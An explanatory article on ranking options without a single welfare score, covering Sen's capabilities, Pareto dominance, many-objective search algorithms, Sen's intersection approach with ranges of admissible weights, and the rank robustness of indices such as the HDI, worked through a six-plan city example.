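# Dominance rankings and incomplete orderings as alternatives to a single welfare score

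## What it means to rank without a single score

Comparing two lives, two countries or two public policies usually means comparing several things at once. For example, people in one country may live longer while people in the other have better schools. A *welfare score* combines these things, or *dimensions*, into one number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. An *incomplete ordering* ranks only some pairs, typically those whose order does not depend on exactly how much each dimension counts.

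The most familiar single number used as a welfare score is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that national income was a poor guide to a nation's welfare. Governments still watch GDP most closely, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). The case for incomplete orderings owes much to Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics. It grew out of his view of what makes a life go well.

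### Functionings and capabilities

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) defined the standard of living by the life a person leads rather than by income or contentment. A man with more money and more food than his neighbour may be worse nourished if he has a parasitic disease. Contentment is also a poor measure, because people who have gone without for a long time can learn to be satisfied with very little. A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A *capability* is the set of combinations of functionings that a person could achieve, which amounts to their real freedom to live in different ways.

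The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* uses a bicycle to distinguish functionings from possessions. A standard bicycle provides no transport for an owner without legs, however delightful they find it. "Real" freedom also requires more than legal permission. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a citizen has the right to vote but lacks the capability to do so because her polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there.

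A life can be written as a list of levels, each from 0 to 10. For example, a woman who keeps a market stall in a hill town eats well and is rarely ill, so her health is 7. She left school at ten, so her education is 3, and no bus serves the town, so her mobility is 2. Her list is (7, 3, 2). She could instead sleep less and attend evening classes, which would make it (6, 6, 2). Her capability is a set of such lists, and it includes both of these whichever she chooses. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, takes this formal definition from Sen.

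The set matters because two people at the same level can differ in what else was open to them. Sen compares a person fasting for religious reasons with a destitute woman who is equally undernourished. Only the person fasting could have eaten. Still, Sen thought that comparisons of living standards could mostly concentrate on the levels people reach, and ranking lives is already difficult with levels alone. A life at (6, 6, 2) is worse than one at (7, 3, 2) in the first dimension but better in the second, so it is unclear which life is better overall.

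Sen declined to give a general answer to how much education should count against health. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he declined even to fix the list of capabilities that count, and called a "fixed and final" list a mausoleum. People assess capabilities for different purposes, from measuring poverty to evaluating human rights, and he held that each purpose needs its own selection and weights, which must come from public discussion. There is also a democratic reason not to let a philosopher settle the weights in advance, since the people whose lives are at issue would have no say in them.

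Index builders fix the weights anyway, because they need a single number. Alkire quotes the 2009 report of the commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, which Sen helped lead for the French president Nicolas Sarkozy. The commission acknowledged "strong demands to develop a single scalar measure", while insisting that quality of life needs many indicators.

### What a single score settles

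The simplest score is a weighted sum. Let health count for half and the other two dimensions for a quarter each:

W = 0.5 × health + 0.25 × education + 0.25 × mobility

The stallholder's present life scores 4.75 and the evening-school life scores 5, so the classes are an improvement. The formula ranks every other pair of lives in the same way, by setting an exchange rate. One point of health is worth two points of education, because their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. The classes lower her health by one point and raise her education by three, which more than makes up for the loss at that rate. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a point of health is worth eight points of education, and her present life scores 6.1 against 5.6, so she would be better off without the classes. More elaborate formulas let the rate vary, so that a point of health counts for more in a sick person's life than in a healthy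 one's, but somebody still has to choose the rate at every level.

There are good reasons to use a single score. It lets a planner compare any set of options and either find the best one or identify a tie. It also makes the weights explicit, so a critic who thinks that mobility counts for too little can change its weight and recompute. A committee that decides by discussion, by contrast, may have applied weights that none of its members could state. A score can also track progress over time. Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, report that an index of well-being rose by 9.5 points in the European Union between 2010 and 2023 and by 1.2 points in the United States. That comparison is much easier to grasp than several columns of separate statistics.

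But the same example shows the weakness of using a single number. Over those years GDP per person grew by 25 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the EU, so the two measures give opposite answers about who did better. They include different things and weight them differently, and nothing in either number justifies those choices.

The main objection to a single score is that its exact weights may have no justification. Nearly everyone agrees that health and education both matter, but hardly anyone could explain why a point of health should be worth two points of education rather than 1.7, and that difference can decide a close comparison. GDP uses market prices as weights, but as Alkire recounts from the commission's report, some things that matter have no price, such as the care parents give their children at home, and other prices are misleading because they leave out environmental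 damage. Alkire concludes that statisticians could treat the weights on capabilities as they treat GDP, which they keep revising without expecting it to become perfect. That seems a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect weights before measuring anything, but it does not help with close comparisons, where imperfections in the weights can change the result.

Sen argued that precision of this kind can be worse than useless, asking, "Why must we reject being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong?" His example was a comparison of China and India. World Bank figures showed output per head growing by 5.0 per cent a year in China and 1.3 per cent in India from 1960 to 1982, and put China 19 per cent ahead in 1982. Those figures imply that China's output per head in 1960 was little more than half of India's, yet Kuznets had estimated it to be about 20 per cent higher than India's in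 1958. Strictly, this shows only that the data were bad, which better data could have fixed. Sen's further point, that separate comparisons are informative without a total, does not depend on the error. Chinese life expectancy was 67 years against 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read against about a third of Indians. On the other side, China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, and its citizens had less access to news.

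Chamberlain (2021), in *The Capabilities Approach to Well-being*, argues that a capability index which ranks every pair, by trading one kind of capability against another, does not measure capabilities as Sen understood them. Chamberlain calls such measures "off-target" but defends them as rough instruments for particular jobs, such as identifying poverty or keeping an international conversation going. That verdict is about right for single scores in general. Their usefulness varies with the job, and the risk lies in treating them as more precise than they are.

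Official bodies use both dashboards and indexes. In May 2026 a United Nations expert group proposed complementing GDP with a dashboard of 31 indicators, as Asianet Newsable's *UN expert group calls for global shift beyond GDP as progress measure* reported. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body that helped run the group's secretariat, also has its own Inclusive Growth Index. Britain publishes 59 measures of national well-being every year, and the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on these and on seven headline measures that appear quarterly. An incomplete ordering lies between an index and a dashboard, which needs no weights but does not produce a ranking by itself.

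### Better, tied and unranked

The definitions all start from one relation, "at least as good as". To be an ordering, complete or not, the relation must be *reflexive*, meaning that every option is at least as good as itself. It must also be *transitive*, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Take any two options x and y. If x is at least as good as y but the reverse does not hold, then x is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they tie. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are an *unranked pair*. *Completeness* is the requirement that this last case never arises, and an incomplete ordering is one that does without the requirement. (The literature also says partial order, quasi-ordering or preorder, with small technical differences.)

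An unranked pair differs from a tie, and treating it as one can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray gives the example of someone who cannot rank saving a human life against winning a certain cash prize. Suppose the prize becomes slightly better. If saving the life and winning the original prize were tied, the better prize would have to rank above saving the life, because it beats something exactly as good. But the person may also be unable to rank saving the life against the better prize, which is consistent if the original pair is unranked but contradictory if it is tied.

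When an ordering is incomplete, "best choice" can also mean two different things. An *optimal* option is at least as good as every available option, while a *maximal* option is one that no available option is better than. Suppose there are three options, and x and y are both better than z but unranked with each other. No option is optimal, because neither x nor y is at least as good as the other, but x and y are both maximal. If x and y were tied instead, both would be optimal. In a complete ordering, the optimal and maximal options are the same, which is why people who work with scores seldom need both words.

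Any finite set of options has at least one maximal option. If we start with any option and keep moving to a better one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option, so we must eventually reach one with no better alternative. An optimal option, however, may not exist. Sen's theory of choice therefore requires only a maximal option. He called this standard maximisation, which Wells (2013), in *Reasoning About Development*, distinguishes from optimisation, the search for the best option.

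A *Hasse diagram*, which takes its name from the German mathematician Helmut Hasse, draws such an ordering. Add a fourth option, w, that is worse than z:

```
x     y
 \   /
  \ /
   z
   |
   w
```

Each letter is an option, and a line joins a worse option below to a better one above. The drawing leaves out lines that transitivity implies, so there is no line between w and x because the route from w up through z to x already shows that x is better. One option is better than another if a route climbs all the way from the worse to the better. The only route from x to y goes down to z and up again, so x and y are unranked. Height alone does not rank two options, so drawing y an inch higher would not change the ordering. The maximal options are those with no line leading upwards. Tied options share a single point. A complete ordering is therefore a vertical chain, and the more a diagram spreads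 sideways, the more pairs the ordering leaves unranked.

### Six plans for a city

Suppose a city is considering six development plans, each scored separately from 0 to 10 for its effect on residents' health, education and mobility. Higher scores are better.

| Plan | Health | Education | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| b | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| c | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| d | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| e | 4 | 7 | 2 |
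| f | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The city has asked an AI system to pick one plan. If the city had supplied weights, this would be trivial. With equal weights, for instance, plans a to f total 18, 16, 16, 18, 13 and 13, so a and d tie for first. But equal weighting is also a choice, and the tie depends on it. If a little weight moves from mobility to health, a wins alone, and if it moves the other way, d does. A heavy enough weight on education puts b first, and a very heavy one on mobility puts f first. So four of the six plans can win, depending on weights that the city has not chosen and that the system has no obvious right to choose for it.

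It still has to pick a plan. How much can it decide from the eighteen numbers in the table before anyone tells it what a point of health is worth?

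## Testing for dominance, and how often it decides

The system can rule out two of the six plans without any weights. Plan a scores higher than plan c on health and education and equals it on mobility, so nobody who cares about these three things has a reason to choose c while a is available. Plan b scores higher than plan e on everything. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, so a dominates c and b dominates e. The options that no other option dominates make up the *Pareto front*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here the front is a, b, d and f.

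### How the test works

Testing a set of options for dominance means choosing the dimensions, scoring each so that more is better, comparing the options pair by pair, and discarding every option that another one dominates. Pollution can be scored by putting a minus sign in front of the amount, but a score for body weight has to measure closeness to a healthy range, because too little is as unhealthy as too much.

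*Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* (Bentley, Clarkson and Levine, 1993) describes a quick way to compare two options. The procedure checks the dimensions in turn until the scores differ and notes which option is ahead. It stops as soon as the other option leads on a later dimension, because the pair is then unranked. For instance, plan a leads b on health and b leads a on education, so there is no need to check mobility. The procedure ranks two of the 15 pairs formed by the six plans. For large sets, the paper's method compares each new option first with options that have recently eliminated others. On 65,536 random options, this method needed an average of 1.04 comparisons per option with two dimensions and 20.5 with five.

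Discarding c does not mean that c is a bad plan. If the city finds it cannot build a, c comes back into consideration, since no other plan dominates it.

The test needs only *ordinal* data, which show which of two scores is higher but not by how much. Suppose the city's analysts decide to square the mobility scores, because the step from 8 to 9 matters more than the step from 2 to 3. With equal weights, f then rises from joint last place to first, with a total of 85 against 38 for a. The dominance results do not change, because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers.

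The dimensions do not need a common unit either. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, compares three people on days of good health in the past year, level of education and arm circumference, a sign of nourishment. Person A has (360, 8, 4), B has (330, 6, 4) and C has (365, 7, 5). A and C both rank above B, and nobody has to decide how many healthy days a level of schooling is worth. The order of A and C would depend on that, so they stay unranked. (Comparisons between people also assume that they value the same things.)

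A dominating option scores higher than the option it dominates under every weighted sum that gives each dimension some positive weight, so no such weights can put c above an option that dominates it. For any unranked pair, some weights favour one option and some favour the other.

### Comparing sets of lives

Comparing two people's capabilities means comparing sets of possible lives. The most cautious rule is *inclusion*, which ranks one set at least as high as another if it contains every life in the other. The stallholder can live at (7, 3, 2) or, with evening classes, at (6, 6, 2). If a new bus also lets her work in the city at (6, 3, 6), she keeps both options and gains a third, so her capability has grown. We can conclude this without using weights or even scores.

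But inclusion misses obvious improvements. Suppose the bus instead raises her mobility by one point in both of her original lives, to (7, 3, 3) and (6, 6, 3). Each life is now better, but the new set does not contain the old one, so inclusion does not rank the two sets. Saith describes a rule of Sen's that handles this case by matching lives across the sets. One set is at least as good as another if, for each life in the other, it offers a corresponding life that is at least as good. The rule still leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

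It is tempting to go further and count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to counting when ranking sets by freedom of choice. The axioms are:

1. All sets with one option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank.

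The first axiom implies that {x} ties with {y}, so the third implies that {x, z} ties with {y, z}. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie, and the second axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

Pattanaik and Xu call the counting principle "naive", and it is a poor guide to capability. Three miserable lives would count for more than the stallholder's two decent ones, because the first axiom takes no account of quality. The third takes no account of how similar the options are. Saith cites an example from Brandolini and D'Alessio, in which a central-bank economist's alternative could have been to be an artist or to be an academic economist. The artist alternative gives a wider choice, but the count is two either way. The count also depends on how finely somebody describes the options, since the same job on the morning shift and on the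 afternoon shift could be one life or two. Counting ranks every pair of sets, but given these flaws, the complete ranking is a reason to reject one of the axioms.

Judging a set by its best life alone has other problems. Saith points out that there may be no single best life when some pairs are unranked, and that a person could lose every other option without changing the set's value. In practice, researchers usually observe only the life that someone leads. Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs propose modelling the other lives open to that person with a mathematical programme with several objectives, in *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*.

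### More dimensions, fewer ranked pairs

Two ranked pairs out of 15 is a modest result, and it gets worse as dimensions accumulate. Suppose that two options have random scores on d dimensions, that the dimensions are independent, and that exact ties never happen. On each dimension, the first option leads with probability 1/2. It leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^d, and so does the second. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

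P(one dominates the other) = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d)

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues use the same argument in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021). With three dimensions, the chance that one plan in a pair dominates the other is 25%, so on average 3.75 of the 15 pairs among six plans would be ranked.

The size of the front takes one more step. Let F(n, d) be the expected number of undominated options among n random ones, and line the options up from best to worst on the last dimension. Only the options ahead of the kth option in this line can dominate it. They already beat it on the last dimension, so one of them dominates it exactly when it is at least as good on the other d − 1. The kth option is therefore on the front if it is on the front of the first k options with the last dimension removed. Each of those k options is equally likely to be there, so the probability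 is F(k, d−1)/k. Adding these up gives

F(n, d) = F(1, d−1)/1 + F(2, d−1)/2 + … + F(n, d−1)/n, with F(n, 1) = 1.

For two dimensions this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Dimensions | Chance of ranking a random pair | Expected front among 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 28.8 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 157 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 401 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 765 |

With two or three dimensions, dominance removes most of a large set because one strong option can eliminate hundreds of others, even though many individual pairs remain unranked. With ten dimensions, it removes less than a quarter of 1,000 options. *Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) traces a well-known approximation for the front's size, (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)! for n options and d dimensions, through several decades of papers. The approximation is reliable only when n is enormous compared with d. For 1,000 options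 and ten dimensions, it gives 99 instead of 765.

As dimensions are added, dominance eventually stops removing options. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, put this threshold at about 2.885 × ln n dimensions for n options. For 1,000 options, the threshold is about 20 dimensions, at which roughly one option is expected to be dominated. Doubling the number of options raises the threshold by only two dimensions. The 31-indicator dashboard that the UN expert group proposed is far above the threshold for any realistic number of countries. If the indicators were independent, the chance that even one of the 193 UN member states dominated another would be about 1 in 58,000.

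### Dimensions that move together or apart

Real indicators are correlated, which greatly affects how often dominance can rank a pair of options. When dimensions rise and fall together, an option that leads on one will probably lead on the others too. For two normally distributed dimensions with correlation ρ, the chance of ranking a pair is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two-thirds at a correlation of 0.5 and one-third at −0.5. The effect is stronger with three dimensions. The chance is 25% if they are independent and 50% if every pairwise correlation is 0.5. It falls to zero if every pairwise correlation is −0.5, because the three standardised scores then always have the same total, so no option can gain on one without losing on another. In the six-plan example, mobility has a correlation of −0.39 with health and −0.81 with education, which helps explain why dominance ranks so few pairs.

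Dimensions are often opposed among serious proposals because, under a fixed budget, money spent on buses is not available for clinics, and because planners rarely put forward a plan that is bad at everything. Bai and colleagues also consider options spread evenly below such a limit, with scores that add up to at most 1. The front then grows roughly as Γ(1/d) × n^((d−1)/d), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For 1,000 options, that is about 56 with two dimensions and 268 with three, against 7.5 and 28.8 for independent scores. The limiting formula runs slightly high, and the exact figure for three dimensions is about 242. Golin's *Maxima in convex regions* shows that with two dimensions and options spread evenly over a convex region, the front grows either like √n or no faster than log n, depending on the region's shape.

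Dominance can leave much undecided in practice, as ratings of American cities show. Bentley and colleagues describe a 1985 almanac that rated 329 metropolitan areas on nine dimensions, including climate, housing and health care, and ranked them by adding the scores. Depending on the weights, 134 of the cities could come first and 150 could come last. Ties aside, a city that can come first under some weights must be undominated, so at least 134 cities, or about 40%, are undominated. If the nine scores were independent, about 260 would be.

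### What happened to search with many objectives

Optimisation researchers ran into this problem because many of their search programs rely on dominance. One is NSGA-II, which *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) calls the most frequently used algorithm in its field. In each round, NSGA-II creates new candidate solutions from the existing ones and merges the two groups. It sorts the merged group by removing the front, then the front of what remains, and so on, and keeps the best half. If a front is too large to keep whole, it gives priority to candidates with few close neighbours, a criterion called *crowding distance*.

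With many objectives, almost every candidate is on the first front, so the sorting barely separates them. Allmendinger and colleagues measured this on 30 artificial problems at each number of objectives, where each solution consisted of ten yes-or-no choices. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the 1,024 possible solutions were on the front. With seven, about half were, and with twenty, more than 99%. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) explains that programs that select by dominance then pick almost at random from the front they have found so far.

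*Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves the failure mathematically on a very simple problem in which every solution is on the Pareto front. With many objectives, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for a time that grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem, even when its population is several times the size of the front. A simpler algorithm, GSEMO, does not have this difficulty on the same problem, though it needs more time when the front is larger. Dominance eliminates nothing there for either algorithm, so the failure must come from how NSGA-II breaks ties, using a crowding distance that discards candidates almost at random.

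Its successor, NSGA-III, instead breaks ties using reference points spread over the range of possible trade-offs. According to *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (2025), it fills places by going through these points and favouring those with the fewest candidates so far. This makes sense if someone will look at the whole front afterwards, but the city needs a single plan, and it can't choose one just by having an even spread of plans.

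### How the choice of dimensions changes the answer

Adding a dimension can remove a ranking between two options, but it cannot create one unless they tie on everything else. A supporter of plan c can therefore stop a from dominating it by finding one more dimension on which c does better, such as noise during construction. If e were also quieter to build than b, all six plans would be on the front. A committee acting in good faith will get the same result if it adds every dimension its members ask for.

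Splitting a dimension can also eliminate dominance. Plans a and c both score 5 on mobility, but if the city replaced mobility with separate scores for buses and cycling, a might get 6 and 4 while c got 4 and 6. Then a would no longer dominate c. With a weighted sum, the city could keep the totals unchanged by giving each new score half of mobility's weight, but a dominance test has no weights to adjust.

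Merging dimensions lets the dominance test decide more often, but a merged score is a small index with its own weights. A city's health score, for example, probably already combines several illnesses and age groups. Saith notes that selecting some functionings over others is an implicit valuation. So dominance needs no weights between dimensions, but it still depends on the judgements used to choose and construct those dimensions.

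A useful check is to drop each dimension in turn and see what changes. In the six-plan example a great deal does:

| Dimension dropped | Pairs ranked, of 15 | Plans on the front |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | a, b, d, f |
| Health | 4 | b, d, f |
| Education | 8 | a, d, f |
| Mobility | 9 | a, b |

Every plan is dominated in at least one row, so the city should choose its dimensions before it sees the scores. Otherwise, people can pick dimensions to suit the plan they already favour.

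### Noise and tiny differences

Even a small difference on one measure can also prevent one plan from dominating another. Plan f has a health score of 1, and plan d is ahead of it by four points on health and two on education. But f stays on the front because its mobility score of 9 is one point above d's. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in machine learning, where a predictive model with a large error can survive for many rounds merely because it is the smallest.

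Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose the plans' scores are their true values, and the city measures each score with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. Plan a would then appear to dominate c only 29% of the time, and b would appear to dominate e 44% of the time. Plan d would also appear to dominate f 22% of the time, although it does not.

An obvious remedy is to add a threshold, so that one plan beats another if it is never behind by more than one point on any score and is ahead by more than one point on at least one. Then d beats f, as most people would probably want. Plans a and c now tie, as do b and e, but the city can still use plain dominance to separate them. *GPU-accelerated Evolutionary Many-objective Optimization Using Tensorized NSGA-III* (2025) lists a related rule, ε-dominance, among the ways to make selection more effective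 when there are many objectives.

But the one-point rule is not transitive. Among three other plans, p (5, 5, 5), q (7, 4, 4) and r (6, 6, 3), q beats p because it gains two points on health and loses only one on each of the others. For similar reasons, r beats q and p beats r. Every plan loses to another, so there is no maximal option, and a planner who kept switching to the better plan would never stop switching.

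Statistical tests have the same weakness. With the errors above, two scores have to differ by more than about 2.8 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the city ignores smaller differences, the rule ranks five pairs: a above e, b above c, and d above c, e and f. No plan then ranks above a, b or d. But the rule also treats a and c as tied and ranks b above c, so a transitive ordering would have to rank b above a, which the rule does not do. Failing to detect a difference between two plans is not evidence that they are equal. The city could instead require a significant lead on every dimension. That rule is transitive, but it ranks none of the 15 pairs.

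Rounding the scores before comparing them keeps transitivity, since it is ordinary dominance applied to coarser numbers. *Effects of Discretization of Decision and Objective Spaces* (2020) gives an example with five objectives where lower is better. The solutions (450, 523, 651, 733, 869) and (453, 510, 621, 703, 870) are unranked, but after rounding the second dominates the first. With rounding, NSGA-II obtained better results on 21 of 30 many-objective problems. However, results can depend on where the rounding boundaries fall. If the city groups its scores as 0–1, 2–3 and so on, d and f are level on mobility and d dominates f. If it groups them as 1–2, 3–4 and so on, their mobility scores of 8 and 9 fall into different groups, and f returns to the front.

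## Narrowing the weights: Sen's intersection approach

Dominance leaves four of the city's six plans on the front because it allows every weighting of the dimensions. Plan f, which scores only 1 on health, can come first only if mobility counts for at least two-thirds of the total, a weighting that hardly anyone in the city would defend. If the city rules out such extreme weightings, more plans may drop out without anyone having to say exactly what a point of health is worth.

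The city's *admissible weights* are the weightings it has not ruled out. Each weighting produces its own ranking of the options, and Sen's *intersection approach* ranks one option above another if and only if all of those rankings do.

### From the burning of Rome to functionings

Sen first developed the idea for a different problem. Utilitarians judge a policy by the total utility of everyone it affects, so they have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had assumed such comparisons were either fully possible or impossible, and developed "a continuum of intermediate assumptions". In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) illustrated these with the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans together lost, even if we could never put everyone's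 utility on one exact scale.

Suppose that burning Rome gives Nero 10 units of utility and takes 1 unit from each of 100 other Romans, but one person's unit may be bigger than another's. If all units are equal, the total falls by 90. If one of Nero's units could be worth anything from half to twice as much as another Roman's, his gain is worth at most 20 of their units, so the fire is still worse than no fire. This remains true as long as Nero's unit must be worth less than ten of another Roman's. With no limit, Nero's gain might outweigh the others' losses, so the fire and no fire are unranked.

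Sen called the intermediate cases *partial comparability*. One measure of its degree is the lowest admissible exchange rate between two people's units divided by the highest, so a range from half to double gives 0.25. Degree 1 allows only one exchange rate and gives the complete utilitarian ranking, while degree 0 allows any exchange rate and leaves only the Pareto principle. Narrowing the range of exchange rates can add rankings but never removes one. In the Roman example any degree above 0.01 is enough, which fits Sen's remark that "rather limited levels of partial comparability" often suffice for social decisions.

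In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen applied the same reasoning to measures of inequality, which often disagree. For example, 12 units of income could be divided among three people as P (2, 5, 5), Q (3, 3, 6) or R (1, 4, 7). P is the most equal by the richest person's share, and Q is the most equal by the poorest person's. R is the least equal on both measures, so P and Q both rank above it, but they remain unranked against each other.

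*Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) extended the approach to functionings. As Gotoh (2007), in *A Note on Capability Comparison and Social Evaluation*, reports, Sen held that the intersection of several valuations is enough for social evaluation, even if some of those valuations are themselves incomplete. (Brun and Tungodden later objected to using the approach to compare people who value the dimensions differently.)

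### Why three weightings are enough

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, give the rule a general form. For three dimensions, and weights that add up to 1, x is at least as good as y if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ ≥ w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ for every admissible weighting (w₁, w₂, w₃).

One option is better than another if it scores at least as high under every admissible weighting and strictly higher under at least one. This rule is an ordinary welfare score when only one weighting is admissible, and the dominance test when every weighting is. Sen's utilitarian version uses the same mathematics, with people in place of dimensions.

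Suppose the city agrees that each dimension should have a weight of at least 0.2. Infinitely many weightings meet that condition, but the city only needs to check (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The admissible weightings form a triangle with these three at its corners, and every other one is a weighted average of them. For example, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) is one quarter of the first corner plus three quarters of the second.

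Because the score is a weighted sum, one plan's lead over another at any blend of the corners is the same blend of its leads at those corners. Plan a leads plan e by 2.6 points at the first corner and 0.2 at the second, so at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) it leads by 0.25 × 2.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.8. A blend of leads cannot be negative if none of them is, so a plan that is never behind at a corner is never behind anywhere in the triangle. Foster and colleagues prove this for any range bounded by linear constraints, such as "health counts for at least as much as mobility". Such a range may have more corners to check, but the number is always finite.

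| Plan | Health at 0.6 | Education at 0.6 | Mobility at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| b | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| c | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| d | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| e | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| f | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The city can now run a dominance test on this table instead of the original one. Plan a ranks above c and e, b ranks above e, and d ranks above e and f. This ranks 5 of the 15 pairs and leaves a, b and d undominated. Plan f, which survived the original test because of a single point of mobility, is now eliminated.

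If every weight has to be at least 0.3, the corners are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and its two permutations. The rule then ranks 12 of the 15 pairs, and only a and d remain. The unranked pairs are a and d, b and c, and e and f, which are the pairs that tie under equal weights. No range centred on equal weights, however narrow, can rank them, because if a small shift of weight from the centre puts one plan ahead, the opposite shift puts the other ahead. Plan a scores higher than d whenever health counts for more than mobility, so agreement on which of the two counts for more would rank that pair.

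The table below shows how the rankings appear as the city raises the lowest weight it allows.

| Lowest weight allowed | Rankings added | Pairs ranked | Plans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a over c, b over e | 2 | a, b, d, f |
| 0.125 | d over f | 3 | a, b, d |
| 0.182 | a over e, d over e | 5 | a, b, d |
| 0.235 | a over f | 6 | a, b, d |
| 0.250 | c over e, d over c | 8 | a, b, d |
| 0.267 | c over f | 9 | a, b, d |
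| 0.273 | a over b, d over b | 11 | a, d |
| 0.286 | b over f | 12 | a, d |
| 0.333 (equal weights) | three ties | 15 | a, d |

Unlike dominance, a range of weights needs more than ordinal data. If the city's analysts squared the mobility scores, f would score higher than d at all three corners of the 0.2 range, reversing their ranking. So a minimum weight of 0.2 has no clear meaning until the city has fixed its scales, and people need to know what a point on each scale stands for before they agree to a range of weights.

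Foster and colleagues also prove a converse, adapting a result by Truman Bewley about choice under uncertainty. Suppose that a ranking is reflexive and transitive, respects dominance, has no sudden jumps, and does not change when we blend both options with the same third option in the same proportions. Then some set of admissible weights must generate it, provided that the possible options form a suitably continuous range. A committee that ranks options in this way is committed to a range of weights even if it has never discussed them. The blending condition is the easiest to doubt, because it makes a point of health count the same at every level of health, whereas many people would count it for more in a sick person's life.

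### How many country rankings survive

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) combines health, education and standard of living. Until 2010 it was a simple average of the three. Foster and colleagues asked which of its country rankings depend on those equal weights.

Their measure of robustness is r = A/(A + B), where A is the higher-ranked country's lead under equal weights and B is the other country's largest lead under any weighting. If the other country can never lead, r is 100%. Otherwise, r measures how far the weights can move from equality towards the extremes before the order could reverse. With three dimensions, an r of 25% means the order holds as long as every weight is at least 0.25. In the six-plan example, a leads b by 2/3 of a point under equal weights but trails by 3 points if only education counts, so r is 18%.

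The published scores for 2004 alone were not enough to judge which rankings to trust. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three dimensions, so the ranking's robustness, r, was 100%. Canada was ahead of Ireland on health, and r was only 14.3%. Moving 0.05 of weight to health from each of the other dimensions was enough to put Canada ahead. Iceland led the United States by twice as much, 0.012, but r was only 27.9%.

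The index's ranking looks robust overall, but much less so among the top ten countries, where changes in rank make news. In an earlier version of the study, Foster, McGillivray and Seth's *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (2009), 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs among 177 countries (69.8%) kept their order under every possible weighting. About 92% did so when every weight was at least 0.25. Many of those pairs matched a rich country with a poor one, and their order was clear without an index. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of 45 pairs kept their order under every weighting, and 20 did so with the 0.25 limit. Switzerland's lead over the Netherlands had a robustness of 0.6%.

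Other indices were much less robust. The share of pairs that kept their order under every weighting was 6.5% for the Index of Economic Freedom, which has ten dimensions. For the Environmental Performance Index, it was 47.4% when the researchers grouped the data into two dimensions, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten. The HDI's share is far above the 25% expected of three independent dimensions, because countries with higher incomes tend to have healthier and better-educated people. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, connect robustness to this kind of association, which also raises the question of redundancy, since an index that gives the same ranking whatever the weights may have dimensions that measure much the same thing.

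### Measuring how much is unranked

The share of unranked pairs depends on which options are available. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, instead measure incompleteness by the width of an interval. Suppose a bet pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. Someone prefers the bet to any sure sum below $30 and prefers any sure sum above $50 to the bet, but cannot rank the bet against the sums in between. Her overall incompleteness at this bet is $20, the width of the interval from $30 to $50.

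Karni and Vierø separate two sources of this indecision. To measure vagueness in her beliefs, they compare the bet with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds, and find the range of odds at which she cannot choose. To measure how unsettled her attitude to risk is, they compare a lottery with known odds with sure sums. The two widths interact, so they do not add up to the overall width.

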